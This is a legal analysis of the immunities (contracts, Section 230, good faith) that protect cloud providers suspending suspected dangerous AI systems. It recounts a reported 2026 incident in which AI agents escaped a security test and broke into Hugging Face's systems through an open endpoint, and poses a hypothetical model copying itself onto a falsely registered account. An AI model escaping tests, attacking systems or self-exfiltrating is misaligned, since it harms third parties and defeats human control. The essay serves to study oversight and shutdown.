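# Legal immunity for cloud and hosting firms that suspend a suspected dangerous AI system

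## What a suspension involves and what an immunity must cover

Cloud and hosting companies rent out computing power, storage and network connections. Many AI systems run on rented machines, so a hosting company can often stop a system by cutting off the account it runs on, even if the company neither built nor operates the system. Here, a *provider* is the firm that rents out the machines, and a *customer* is the person or firm that holds the account. A *suspension* is any step by which the provider cuts off, freezes or limits the customer's system, short of deleting it.

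Providers nearly always act on suspicion, for example when strange traffic leaves an account or another company complains of an attack. If the suspicion proves wrong, the customer has lost its service for nothing and may sue. A provider that expects to lose such a suit has a reason to wait, which a legal immunity can remove. The two main American candidates, neither of which Congress wrote for AI systems, are Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Act, which protects online services that restrict material they consider objectionable, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which authorizes certain defenses against cyberattack.

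In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) classified 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that the system was stopped in 241 of them, in 34 cases by a platform or cloud provider. The true number of provider suspensions is probably higher, since a suspension that prevents harm seldom reaches an incident database. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found none in force that deals with the servers, chips and power supply an AI system runs on. A provider that suspends a system therefore has to look for protection in older, more general law.

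### The acts that make up a suspension

"Shutting it down" usually means several different acts, and a law that covers one of them may not cover the next.

The provider starts by inspecting the workload. It can see processor use, traffic volumes and billing details, but often not what the machines are computing. As Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and "confidential computing", which processes data inside isolated hardware that the cloud operator cannot see into. Suspicion therefore tends to rest on outward signs, and to learn more, the provider may have to capture the customer's traffic or open its files.

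The provider can then limit the system to different degrees. Throttling slows it down by giving it less processing power or bandwidth. Cutting network access leaves the machines running but isolates them, which halts an attack on outsiders and keeps the evidence in memory. Freezing pauses the machines. All of these measures have limited effect. Perez points out that an agent (a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools) ordinarily runs on one firm's servers while the model runs on another's. If a provider shuts down the agent's server, someone can restart the program elsewhere, and the shutdown does not reverse payments already made or messages already sent. An abrupt halt can also cause damage if it interrupts a task.

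A careful provider will keep a copy of the frozen machines as evidence and to restore the customer's service if the suspicion was wrong. With an AI system, that copy may include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which can be the most valuable thing the customer owns. The provider may also warn other firms, such as the victims of an attack or rival providers to which the system might move.

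Deletion falls outside the definition of a suspension, but a provider that believes it is holding a dangerous model may want to delete it. Deletion is the only act that cannot be reversed. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Fine Print* notes that cloud contracts commonly make customers solely responsible for their own backups. The provider may therefore be destroying the only copy.

### Who could sue, and for what

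The customer is the obvious plaintiff. Its own users might sue too, for example a clinic whose booking system ran on the suspended account. So might third parties who had no dealings with either side and lost money in the outage. Five claims matter most:

- **Breach of contract** is a failure to do what a binding agreement requires.
- **Interference with business** is the deliberate disruption of someone's contracts or expected business with others, for an improper purpose or by improper means.
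- **Conversion** is control over another's property so serious that the wrongdoer should pay its full value. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property here; New York's highest court accepted that electronic records can, in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007).
- **Unlawful interception** is the capture of the contents of communications in transit without consent or another legal ground. US federal wiretap law lets the people affected sue.
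- **Antitrust** claims of the relevant kind allege an agreement between firms that unreasonably restrains trade.

Two more familiar but less central claims are negligence, which is harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and defamation, which is a false statement that damages a reputation.

| Act | Likeliest plaintiffs | Likeliest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the workload | Customer; people who communicate with its system | Unlawful interception; breach of contract (privacy terms) |
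| Throttling | Customer | Breach of contract |
| Cutting network access | Customer; its users; third parties hit by the outage | Breach of contract; interference; negligence |
| Freezing the machines | Customer; its users; third parties hit by the outage | Breach of contract; interference; conversion, if the customer loses access to its data |
| Keeping a copy | Customer; the model's owner, if that is someone else | Conversion; breach of contract |
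| Warning other firms | Customer | Breach of contract (privacy terms); defamation; interference; antitrust, if the firms agree to act together |
| Deleting data | Customer; the model's owner | Conversion; breach of contract |

Parler, a social network, brought three of these claims against AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in January 2021. AWS had suspended Parler's account with about a day's notice over posts that encouraged violence. Parler alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter, skipped a contractual 30-day period for fixing breaches, and interfered with its business. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that would have put it back online during the case.

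### The contract usually gives the first answer

The judge refused mostly because of the service agreement, according to FindLaw's text of *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*. The agreement let AWS suspend or terminate service immediately, on notice, if Parler was in breach, and Parler did not deny that posts on its site broke AWS's rules. The interference claim failed at this stage for much the same reason, because Washington state law does not treat exercising one's legal interests in good faith as improper. Parler offered almost no evidence for its antitrust claim. The judge did not dismiss any of the claims, though, and a customer suspected by mistake would deny breaking the rules, which Parler did not do.

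Current terms already give providers broad power to suspend customers. Under AWS's June 2026 customer agreement, the company may suspend an account immediately upon notice if it "reasonably" determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or any third party, could expose anyone to liability, or could be fraudulent. (*Provision record*, from the online terms tracker ConductAtlas, shows the same power to suspend for material breach in a version dated 14 August 2026.) The customer must keep paying fees during the suspension. It cannot recover lost profits or the value of its content, and AWS's liability for most other losses is capped at twelve months' fees. An immunity adds little where terms like these clearly cover both the provider's act and the person suing.

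The suspension clause in AWS's customer agreement covers access and use, which includes throttling, disconnection and probably freezing. In the same agreement, AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it, so AWS would breach the agreement if it voluntarily gave a warning that included such content. It is less clear whether AWS could delete content. AWS promises to leave content in place for 30 days after an account ends unless it terminates the account for cause, and the customer would dispute whether it had cause.

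The word "reasonably" is also open to dispute. Fortune (2016) reported that Google cut off CareSet, a startup, over unexpected network traffic. CareSet could not understand Google's warning email or open the remedy it linked to, and three days later its account was gone. CareSet first suspected that Google's intrusion detection had misread the traffic. A court would have to hear evidence to decide whether a provider in Google's position had acted reasonably.

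Large customers may also have negotiated better terms. Click-through contracts tend to favor the provider, while negotiated ones start out more balanced, according to CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?* (2021). Although the AWS agreement gives outsiders no rights, it doesn't remove any they already have, so the clinic whose booking system went down can still sue AWS for negligence, and the damages cap would not apply. AWS can then demand that its customer cover the loss, but this helps only if the customer can pay.

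### Four kinds of protection

When the contract does not address the suspension, is disputed, or does not bind the person suing, the provider needs a legal rule to protect it. Such rules differ considerably in what they do.

An *immunity* defeats a claim even if the act would otherwise be a legal wrong. For example, if a witness says something false and damaging about someone in court, that person generally cannot sue the witness for defamation.

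An *authorization* makes an act lawful under the laws it names but does not necessarily bar a lawsuit over it. A building permit, for example, lets an owner build without violating the zoning code, but a neighbor whose wall cracks because of the work can still sue.

A *defense limited to damages* protects a provider from having to pay damages but not from other court orders. Under the Local Government Antitrust Act of 1984, for example, an American city that breaks antitrust law owes no damages, but a judge can still order it to stop. A provider with this kind of defense could still be ordered to switch the suspended system back on, which is the remedy Parler asked for. If the suspicion about an AI system was correct, that would be the most dangerous remedy available.

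A *hosting exemption* relieves a provider of liability for what its customers store. If a customer stores libelous material on a rented server, the person libeled generally cannot recover damages from a host that knew nothing about it. The exemption does not protect the provider from a customer who sues because the hosting stopped.

How early a protection takes effect can matter as much as how much it covers. A defendant in a US court can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the lawsuit at the start based only on the complaint. The judge assumes the customer's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would entitle the customer to a remedy. If an immunity applies on those facts, the case ends before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and let its people testify under oath. A protection that depends on what the provider knew, or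 on whether it acted reasonably, will often require that evidence. Discovery is expensive, and here it could also reveal how the provider detects dangerous systems.

The delay can be long. Perez recounts how LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a firm that scraped its pages, and hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block. More than five years passed before a district court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on scraping. A provider that faces such a delay even when it is right may well leave a doubtful system running. Arbitration does not remove the problem. Most US customers of AWS have to bring their claims before an arbitrator, who can also order a service restored, and courts review the arbitrator's decision only narrowly.

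### Three test cases

**Case A.** A customer's AI agent, running on rented servers, is breaking into other firms' computers. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They launched the attack from the cloud of a third firm, Modal. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, one of its customers had put an application online that ran whatever code a visitor submitted, without requiring a login. Modal's isolation held, and no other customer's work was affected. Its chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the rogue agent had used this customer's open access point. The account holder was therefore a victim of the agent rather than its operator. This complicates the case, because a provider can have excellent evidence of an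 attack when the customer who loses service has done nothing worse than leave an access point open. Even then, terms like those of AWS favor the provider, because they make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, whether or not they authorized it.

In **Case B**, a copied AI model runs on an account opened with false details and has attacked nothing yet. The provider may be unable to tell whether a thief put it there or the model copied itself. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends strong identity checks at cloud companies as one way to find rogue systems. It also describes shutting a system down as fairly straightforward while it stays inside data centers and much harder once it has spread to personal computers, which is a reason to act early.

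In Case B, the provider's legal exposure comes less from suspending the account than from what it does with the model afterwards. The model cannot sue, because courts hear only people and legal entities such as companies. Whoever opened the account could try, but would have to come forward under a real name and rely on a contract obtained by fraud, which the provider can generally cancel. A person whose identity the account holder stole has lost nothing through the suspension. The model's rightful owner would probably welcome the suspension, but might object if the provider deleted the model, kept a copy or shared it. Innocent users of a service run from the account could also sue. A harmless customer who gave a false name for privacy has a real grievance but a weak claim, since the false details alone would usually justify the suspension.

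**Case C.** A lawful customer's model is suspected of having a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, but it does not attack computers. Neither network traffic nor the size of a computing job reveals what the model can do. US regulators faced this problem in January 2024 with a draft rule that would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs for models that could assist cyberattacks. The draft did not specify how to determine a model's capabilities, and Lu argues that compliance would have required providers to examine customers' data as well as usage figures. A provider in Case C has the same difficulty and has also made privacy promises to its customers. It can argue that a model able to help make a pathogen is a "security risk" to third parties under its suspension clause, but the customer will answer that the phrase means computer security. The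 customer is also identified, solvent and losing revenue every day, so it is by far the most likely of these customers to sue.

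## Whether a running AI system is "objectionable material" under Section 230

Congress added Section 230 to the Communications Act in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, which was mainly about keeping pornography away from children. The year before, a New York court had held Prodigy, an online service with public message boards, responsible for libelous posts because it had chosen to filter what its users wrote. The ruling gave other services a reason to filter nothing. Section 230 overruled that decision, and its subsection (c)(2) also protects a service from lawsuits by people whose material it blocks. A provider that suspends an AI system would rely on this subsection.

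Section 230(c)(2)(A) bars civil liability for a step "voluntarily taken in good faith" that blocks material or makes it less available, if the provider considers the material "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable". The protection is still in force, according to PolicyRisk's *§230 Protection for Private Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material*, an online copy of the US Code last updated in September 2026. Where it applies, it bars claims by anyone, including people who never signed the provider's contract. It could therefore defeat a negligence claim from a clinic whose booking system ran on the suspended account.

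The good faith and voluntariness elements concern the provider's conduct, and the others concern what kind of firm it is, what it suspended, and why it objected.

### Cloud companies as interactive computer services

An *interactive computer service* is any service, system or software supplier that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". A company that rents servers to thousands of customers seems to fit easily. The Ninth Circuit read the definition broadly in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). That court hears federal appeals from the western states, including Washington and California, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their headquarters. Kaspersky sold antivirus software that ran on the buyer's own computer, but the court held that the company qualified because its servers supplied updates to the software. The court refused to limit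 the definition to services that connect people to the internet, because the text requires only that multiple users have access to a server.

By the same logic, a cloud company should qualify even when it rents a whole physical machine to one customer, since all its customers log in through shared servers to manage their machines. The protection also covers *users* of an interactive computer service, which would help a small host that rents its own capacity from a larger one.

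AWS regards itself as covered by Section 230. In a California case, it argued that the statute barred a court order over an incident report it hosted (Amazon Web Services, 2024). AWS was defending its hosting, but the same definition of who is covered applies when a provider stops hosting.

However, in *Joel Fink v. Altare Publishing, Inc*, a suit over advertising emails, a California court first accepted that Namecheap, which sells domain names and web hosting, was an interactive computer service. The court later wrote that it was "no longer convinced", at least at that stage and "in this context". This doubt did not decide the outcome, because the plaintiff had not alleged that Namecheap created or sent the emails. But it suggests that a firm with several lines of business should be ready to show that the particular service it suspended meets the definition.

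### Software as material

Section 230 does not define "material". The Ninth Circuit has twice applied the subsection to software, with little discussion of the word. In *Zango*, some of the blocked software was already running on people's computers. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed its programs and agreed to see advertisements. It complained that Kaspersky's product disabled its toolbar and displayed a warning each time one of its programs tried to reach the internet. The court treated this as restricting access to material. The decision is useful authority for a provider that stops an AI agent, although Zango argued mainly about which companies the law protects and hardly at all about what counts as material.

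A cloud suspension also differs from what Kaspersky did, which was to block a potential user's access to a program. A provider that freezes an attacking agent is usually protecting the agent's victims, who never wanted access to it.

The provider's lawyer would do best to describe the suspended system as files or as traffic. The agent's code and the model's weights are files on the provider's disks, and a freeze makes them unavailable. The agent's requests to other computers are messages, much like email, and cutting the network connection blocks them. Describing the system as computing power would weaken the argument. If the provider stops a training run that exchanges nothing with the outside world, it has withdrawn processor time, and it is hard to call that a restriction on "material." The customer can still argue that a provider unable to see inside the machines never formed a view of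 any material. Spam filtering is a partial counterexample, because some filters judge messages by where they come from or how many arrive.

Section 230 protects actions that "restrict" availability, which covers only some of what a provider does during a suspension. Throttling, disconnecting and freezing a system all restrict its availability. Deletion arguably does too, but a customer that has lost its only copy will say that Congress protected blocking, not destruction. Inspecting a workload or keeping a copy of it does not restrict availability. Section 230 also does not affect communications privacy law, so it does not bar a claim for unlawful interception. It does not limit intellectual property law either, which the Ninth Circuit takes to mean federal rights such as copyrights and patents. A model's owner who claimed copyright in the weights could therefore sue over the provider's copy.

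### Two readings of "otherwise objectionable"

The hardest question is whether an AI system can be "otherwise objectionable". On the broad reading, it is if the provider sincerely considers it so. The law professor Eugene Volokh once defended this view in a post on his blog, *Platform Immunity and "Platform Blocking and Screening of Offensive Material"*. He relied on the word "considers", which makes the provider's opinion the test. He also noted that "excessively violent" and "harassing" had no settled legal definitions in 1996, which suggests that Congress meant to leave the decision to the service. A provider that sincerely regarded a hosted AI system as dangerous would satisfy this reading almost automatically.

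Volokh later changed his mind. In *Interpreting § 230(c)(2)*, Candeub and Volokh (2021) argue for reading "otherwise objectionable" narrowly, based on *ejusdem generis*, the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those listed. They compare a case about a fisherman who threw illegally caught fish overboard to hide them from inspectors. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. The Supreme Court held that the law did not cover fish, even though a fish is a tangible object, and the lead opinion relied partly on the words surrounding that phrase. Candeub and Volokh argue that if "otherwise objectionable" meant anything a service dislikes, the words before it would be pointless.

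The argument depends on the listed words sharing a feature, but they are a mixed group. Candeub and Volokh find the shared feature in the rest of the 1996 act. Congress had long thought it could regulate lewd, violent and harassing communications over telephones, cable or broadcasting, and the same act dealt with each of them. The catchall phrase would then extend to related matters in the act, such as anonymous threats, unwanted repeated communications and attempts to entice minors, but not to political opinions. Volokh keeps this position in *Adam Candeub & Eugene Volokh, "Interpreting 47 U.S.C. § 230(c)(2)"*, his summary of the published article.

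An AI agent that steals passwords is hard to fit into that list. The closest category is "unwanted repeated communications," which could perhaps describe an agent that floods a company with login attempts, but not one that breaks in quietly.

Candeub and Volokh were writing about whether states may forbid social networks to discriminate by political viewpoint, and they touch on computer security only briefly, when discussing spam. They say the narrow reading would not stop anyone from filtering spam, because a private company may block what it likes unless some other law requires it to carry the material. They also doubt that courts would treat spam filtering as a wrong. This is less reassuring for a cloud provider, which has usually signed a contract to keep the customer's machines running.

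A third reading would suit providers better. In a 2014 article that Candeub and Volokh cite, Nicholas Conlon proposed that the kinds of material listed in Section 230 all degrade the quality of the service for its users. That would cover an agent that consumes bandwidth and gets the provider's internet addresses blacklisted, but not a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

Candeub and Volokh collect decisions in which several trial courts read "objectionable" narrowly. In *National Numismatic Certification v. eBay* (2008), a federal court in Florida found it "difficult to accept" that the term covered an auction of coins that might be counterfeit. Another court refused in the same year to apply it to Google's rules requiring some advertisers to disclose prices and cancellation terms, because those rules concerned fair dealing in business. In *Song fi v. Google* (2015), YouTube had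 removed a music video because it believed someone had artificially inflated the view count. The court understood why fake views were a problem for YouTube, but held that this did not make material objectionable under the statute.

### The spam cases

Email providers have done much better in court, and their cases are the most similar to a cloud suspension because the blocked material put a load on the provider's equipment. In *E360Insight, LLC v. Comcast Corp* (2008), a marketing firm that was paid to email millions of people sued Comcast for blocking its messages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for Comcast without waiting for evidence. It remarked that the volume might have overloaded Comcast's network even if every recipient had wanted the emails.

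The overload point appears in the opening description of the dispute, though, and the ruling on immunity relied on Comcast's own view of the emails. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge James Zagel saw "no question" that Comcast considered the emails objectionable, since it had built programs to stop them. A provider can therefore cite the case more confidently for the broad reading than for a rule that harm to networks is always objectionable.

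Holomaxx, another marketing firm, sued Microsoft and Yahoo for filtering its mail. MediaPost's *Yahoo, Microsoft Win Spam-Filtering Lawsuits* reported that Holomaxx sent 3 million messages a day through Microsoft's servers and 6 million through Yahoo's. Holomaxx conceded that at least 0.5% of the Microsoft messages (about 15,000 a day) and 0.1% of the Yahoo messages (about 6,000 a day) went to invalid addresses or to people who had opted out. It argued that the rest was legitimate business email and that Section 230 did not protect companies that blocked it.

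Judge Jeremy Fogel disagreed. He noted that "no court has articulated specific, objective criteria" for testing a provider's view of what is objectionable, and he did not supply any, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Bulk Emailers (Mostly) Lose Three 47 USC 230(c)(2) Rulings* (2011). He held that the companies could consider the emails "harassing", even at Yahoo's 0.1% error rate. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, adds that the judge allowed the immunity to support a motion to dismiss, which matters to a provider that wants to avoid discovery. The first order, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Holomaxx Technologies Corporation v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2011), let Holomaxx amend part of its complaint. The amended version also failed, and the judge dismissed both cases for good that August, according to Word to the Wise's *Amendment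 was futile* (2011).

Holomaxx lost without any ruling on how far the catchall extends, because "harassing" is one of the listed words. A New Jersey court went further in *Smith v. Trusted Universal Standards*, finding that nothing in the surrounding text limited "otherwise objectionable" to patently offensive items, so spam could qualify. It still refused Comcast, Cisco and Microsoft the immunity at that stage. *Internet Access Provider & Blocklist Publishers Denied 230(c)(2) Immunity for Anti-Spam Efforts*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes that result as contrary to earlier cases. Winning on this element therefore does not guarantee early dismissal.

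The California Court of Appeal's *Pallorium, Inc. v. Stephen J. Jared* (2007) is less famous but may be the most useful case for questions about AI agents. Jared ran a filter that used data on open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages for anyone and so attract spammers. Such a filter can block a message without reading it, by checking whether the sending server has a weakness that strangers exploit. The court upheld Jared's immunity. A provider makes a similar judgment when it suspends a customer whose unprotected application has let an agent in. However, the opinion is unpublished, so parties generally cannot cite it as precedent in California courts.

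Providers won the cases about spam, which burdened networks and pestered recipients. They lost the cases about doubtful coins, inflated view counts and incomplete advertisements, which were deceptive or unfair but did not attack anyone's equipment. Neither theory of the phrase quite explains this difference. If later courts follow the pattern, providers will have a better chance of immunity for suspending an AI system that is doing something to other computers than for suspending one with a suspicious origin or a worrying ability.

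### Security software and the competitor problem

The most important appellate ruling on the phrase "objectionable material" is the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019). Both companies sold security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016 Malwarebytes broadened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users did not seem to like, and its software began quarantining Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma sued for interference with its business, deceptive practices and false advertising. Malwarebytes won a dismissal under Section 230, and Enigma appealed.

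The appeals court revived the suit by two votes to one. It held that software is not "otherwise objectionable" when the provider's objection is that it benefits a competitor. Enigma had alleged that motive, which was enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, writing that the text contained no exception for competitors and that Congress should fix the law if it was too broad.

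Although Malwarebytes lost, much of the court's reasoning helps providers. Enigma had also asked the court to limit the catchall phrase "otherwise objectionable" to sexual or violent material. The judges refused because the listed words differ too much to have a common theme, and they thought the catchall was probably meant for unwanted content that Congress could not foresee in the 1990s. They added that even if the list did limit the catchall, "spam, malware and adware" could count as close enough to harassing material. That statement is the most helpful one in the case law for a provider that has stopped an attacking AI agent, but it was not necessary to the decision, and the court expressly left open how the catchall relates to the rest of the list. Candeub and Volokh argue that the judges missed the common theme because they did not look at the rest of the 1996 act.

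The part of *Enigma* about competitors could make it harder for the largest cloud companies to claim immunity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent machines to AI developers and also sell their own AI models, so a suspended developer can allege that the safety concern was an excuse to hurt a rival. If the complaint makes this plausible, the provider probably loses its early dismissal in the Ninth Circuit, even if the allegation later proves false. A hosting company with no AI products is in a safer position.

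Such a case can last for years. The trial court dismissed the suit again two years later, this time because it found Enigma's claims themselves weak, according to *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived part of the suit, holding that words such as "malicious" and "threat" can be factual claims that a court may test. A provider that tells other firms a customer's AI system is malicious can expect a similar argument.

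### Firms that supply blocking tools

Paragraph (B) of the same subsection separately protects any action taken to give others "the technical means to restrict access" to the kinds of material in paragraph (A). Kaspersky won under this paragraph when Zango sued it for interference, trade libel and unfair practices. Zango wanted a court order as well as money, but the immunity barred all of its claims.

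The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Kaspersky gave its users a tool for blocking programs that the company had classified as malware. Zango said the product overrode users who wanted Zango's programs, but the judges thought this made no difference, since anyone unhappy with the blocking could uninstall Kaspersky and buy something else. Paragraph (B) does not mention good faith. The judges did not decide whether courts should read that requirement into it, because Zango raised the question too late. Zango had also given up the argument that its software was not objectionable.

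Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about its possible consequences. He gave the example of a web browser that secretly removes search results critical of its maker. Users who never learned of the blocking would have no reason to switch browsers. In *Enigma*, where the trial court had relied on paragraph (B), the appeals court later adopted part of his concern by excluding objections based on competition.

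Paragraph (B) could plausibly protect a company that sells website owners a filter for recognizing AI agents and rejecting their requests, if the operator of a blocked agent sues. Like Kaspersky, the company supplies software that screens content, and its customers choose to install it. If the filter receives regular updates from the company's servers, it probably also meets the definition of an interactive computer service. The company's case is weaker than Kaspersky's, however, because Kaspersky kept unwanted programs away from users, whereas this filter keeps agents away from a website whose contents nobody finds objectionable. The company would have to argue that the agent's incoming requests are the objectionable material, as incoming emails were in the spam cases.

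A tool that only detects agents is harder to fit within the immunity, because an alert does not restrict anything. The nearest support is again *Pallorium*, in which the defendant shared both his filter and his database of open relays. A detection service looks more like that database if it supplies a list of addresses that a firewall can block than if it sends a written warning.

Paragraph (B) does not protect the suspension itself, because a provider that freezes an account uses its own controls and does not make them available to anyone else. If a provider suspends a customer because a detection tool it bought raised a false alarm, the toolmaker might be immune under paragraph (B) while the provider has to satisfy paragraph (A), including its good-faith requirement. A provider that sends its blocklist to other firms might be able to use paragraph (B), but only for sharing the list.

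### Amazon's suspension of Parler

Parler's suit against AWS in January 2021 gave a court the chance to apply Section 230 to a cloud suspension. In its *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), AWS said that over seven weeks it had alerted Parler to more than 100 posts advocating violence. It argued that it had restricted access to material it considered "excessively violent" and "harassing". Both terms are listed in the statute, so AWS did not need the catchall "otherwise objectionable". It cited *Holomaxx* and the trial court's decision in *Zango* to argue that the provider's own view of the material was what counted, and invoked Section 230(c)(1), the separate protection for publishers, in a footnote.

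The judge refused the injunction because of the contract and Parler's lack of evidence, and she never ruled on Amazon's Section 230 arguments. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* noted that she did not discuss those arguments, and found them disturbing to the extent that they would block antitrust claims. Parler later withdrew the federal case, according to the docket on Justia (2021). *Parler* is therefore a precedent about contracts and injunctions, and on Section 230 it shows only how a cloud company's lawyers would plead the defense.

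In its brief, AWS raised Section 230(c)(2) against the interference and antitrust claims but not against the contract claim. There is good reason for such caution, because Volokh argued in his earlier post for The Volokh Conspiracy that a service can waive this immunity by contract. On his view, a provider that breaks a binding promise to keep material online should not be able to use it. The Ninth Circuit once remarked in a footnote that the subsection protects services from claims "such as breach of contract" over removed postings, but it later observed in *Zango* that the subsection had not been relevant to that earlier case, so the remark carries little weight. Breach of contract may thus be both the customer's most likely claim and the one the immunity is least certain to defeat.

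AWS also cut off everything on Parler's site, including millions of harmless posts. When a provider suspends a whole account because of one AI agent, the customer can argue that the immunity covers only the part the provider objected to. The provider will answer that it had no practical way to separate that part from the rest. This answer was somewhat persuasive in Parler's case, because the site's chief executive had admitted to a backlog of 26,000 reported posts. It is less persuasive if the provider could have blocked a single machine.

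### Likely results in the three test cases

None of the rulings above involved an AI agent or a trained model, so the argument below is an extrapolation from cases about email, security software and websites.

**Case A**, in which the agent breaks into other firms' computers, is the strongest for the provider. The agent's traffic is easy to describe as material, and it closely resembles malware, which the Ninth Circuit was willing to treat as close to harassing material. A provider in that circuit would probably satisfy the elements discussed here and could reasonably hope to do so on a motion to dismiss. A court that adopted Candeub and Volokh's reading might well reject the defense, since breaking into computers has little to do with indecency or harassment.

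Immunity in Case A is harder to justify on the facts of the Modal incident, where the account holder had merely left an access point open. Suspending the account shuts down the customer's application along with the agent, even though the application was not malicious. *Pallorium* supports the provider, because an open relay can also belong to someone who never meant to send spam. The provider's position would be stronger if it first blocked only the outgoing attack and suspended the whole account when that failed.

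In **Case B**, the copied model on an account opened with false details, the provider objects to where the model came from and what it might do next. That makes the case uncomfortably similar to those about counterfeit coins and inflated view counts. Evidence that the model copied itself onto the account would help the provider considerably, because a program that spreads without permission is a familiar kind of malware. If the only evidence were a false name, the provider would need the broad reading to win on this element. The provider may never need the immunity, because the account holder's own claim would be so weak, but an innocent user of a service run from the account could still bring the question to court.

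**Case C** concerns a lawful customer whose model may be able to help make a pathogen. The word "material" is less of a problem here than in the other cases, since instructions for making a pathogen are information in the ordinary sense. It is harder to establish that the material is objectionable, because the provider only suspects that the model *could* produce such instructions and may have no example of it doing so. A sincere belief that the model is dangerous is enough on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading the provider almost certainly loses. Even Conlon's version does not help, because the model does not degrade the service for anyone. The spam cases also offer little support, since the model does not burden a network.

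If the provider in Case C also sells AI models, the customer can allege that the provider wanted to damage a competitor. Under *Enigma*, the lawsuit would probably survive a motion to dismiss if that allegation were plausible. A customer with a negotiated contract would also sue for breach, and AWS did not raise Section 230(c)(2) as a defense to the breach claim it faced.

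## Good faith, and the separate protection for publishers

A provider that persuades a court that a suspended AI system was "otherwise objectionable" may still lose the protection of Section 230(c)(2)(A), which covers only action "voluntarily taken in good faith". A separate paragraph, Section 230(c)(1), has neither condition, and online services regularly use it to defeat suits over closed accounts. But it protects publishers, and a firm that rents out computers may not count as one.

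### Honest mistakes

Section 230 does not define good faith. Courts have mostly asked whether the provider honestly acted for the reason it gave, not whether that reason was correct. This helps a provider whose suspicion turns out to be wrong.

The clearest example is a New York case, *Word of God Fellowship v. Vimeo* (2022), which involved a business contract much like a cloud customer's. Daystar, a Christian television network, had hired the video host Vimeo to store and distribute up to 2,000 hours of video a year. Vimeo deleted five of Daystar's videos that linked vaccines to autism, because its rules banned false or misleading claims about vaccine safety. Daystar sued for breach of contract and argued that the videos were accurate. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case at the outset, according to Goldman's *Vimeo Wins Section 230(c)(2)(A) Ruling on Motion to Dismiss*. It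 held that Vimeo did not have to prove the videos false or consult a medical expert before deleting them, and that this rule covered commercial customers too.

By this reasoning, a provider in Case C, where a lawful customer's model may be able to help make a pathogen, would not have to prove that the model has this ability or hire a biologist before suspending it. An expert's opinion would still be useful evidence that the concern was real.

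The Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont, was similarly lenient in *James Domen v. Vimeo, Inc* (2021). A religious group, Church United, had uploaded 89 videos to Vimeo. Vimeo flagged five for promoting efforts to change people's sexual orientation, gave the group 24 hours to remove them, and deleted the whole account about two weeks later. The group argued that this showed bad faith, since Vimeo could have deleted only the five videos and had left similar ones by other people online. The judges disagreed, holding that the statute does not require any particular form of restriction and that a service can enforce its rules imperfectly without acting in bad faith. The first holding would help a provider that shuts down a whole account to stop one agent.

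However, the panel reheard the case and replaced this opinion later in 2021, so a provider cannot cite it as binding law. The judges in Daystar's case relied on the trial court's decision in *Domen* instead, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute.

### When courts want evidence first

Other courts have refused to decide good faith from the complaint alone. In *Smith v. Trusted Universal Standards*, the spam-filtering case, the New Jersey court declined to grant Comcast, Cisco and Microsoft the immunity early. A federal court in Pennsylvania took the same approach in March 2026 in *Thompson v. The Meet Group*. Thompson alleged that Tagged, a social network, had closed a livestreaming account and stolen $10,000. Goldman recounts in *Section 230's Application to Account Terminations, CSAM, and More* that the judge said the immunity depended on facts outside the complaint, such as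 why Tagged had disabled the account and what Thompson had posted. The alleged theft might also have defeated good faith.

Thompson still lost, because the terms of service let Tagged close accounts and the judge held that Thompson had no convertible property in the account. A cloud customer that lost its own data or model weights, and not just an account, would have a better conversion claim.

A 2017 case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *e-ventures Worldwide, LLC v. Google, Inc.*, shows how little evidence of a bad motive a customer may need. e-ventures helped clients rank higher in search results without paying Google for placement. In 2014 Google removed all of the firm's websites from search results for breaking its rules against spam. Google's suspicion was well founded, since a consultant had told e-ventures that its sites were "way out of bounds", and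 e-ventures admitted that one of them held 18,000 articles copied from elsewhere.

But Google had at first only demoted some of the sites. It decided to remove them all on the day an anonymous tipster sent it a list of e-ventures' customers. E-ventures said this showed that Google wanted to protect its advertising revenue. One judge refused to dismiss the suit on the complaint. After both sides gathered evidence, a second judge held that the timing and other circumstances left a genuine dispute about Google's good faith. Even if Google was right about the spam, it may have removed the sites for another reason.

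Google won on different grounds. The judge compared Google's search results to a newspaper editor's choice of articles, which the First Amendment protects whatever the editor's motive. A cloud company could hardly make this argument about most rented machines, because it does not select and arrange its customers' software for an audience.

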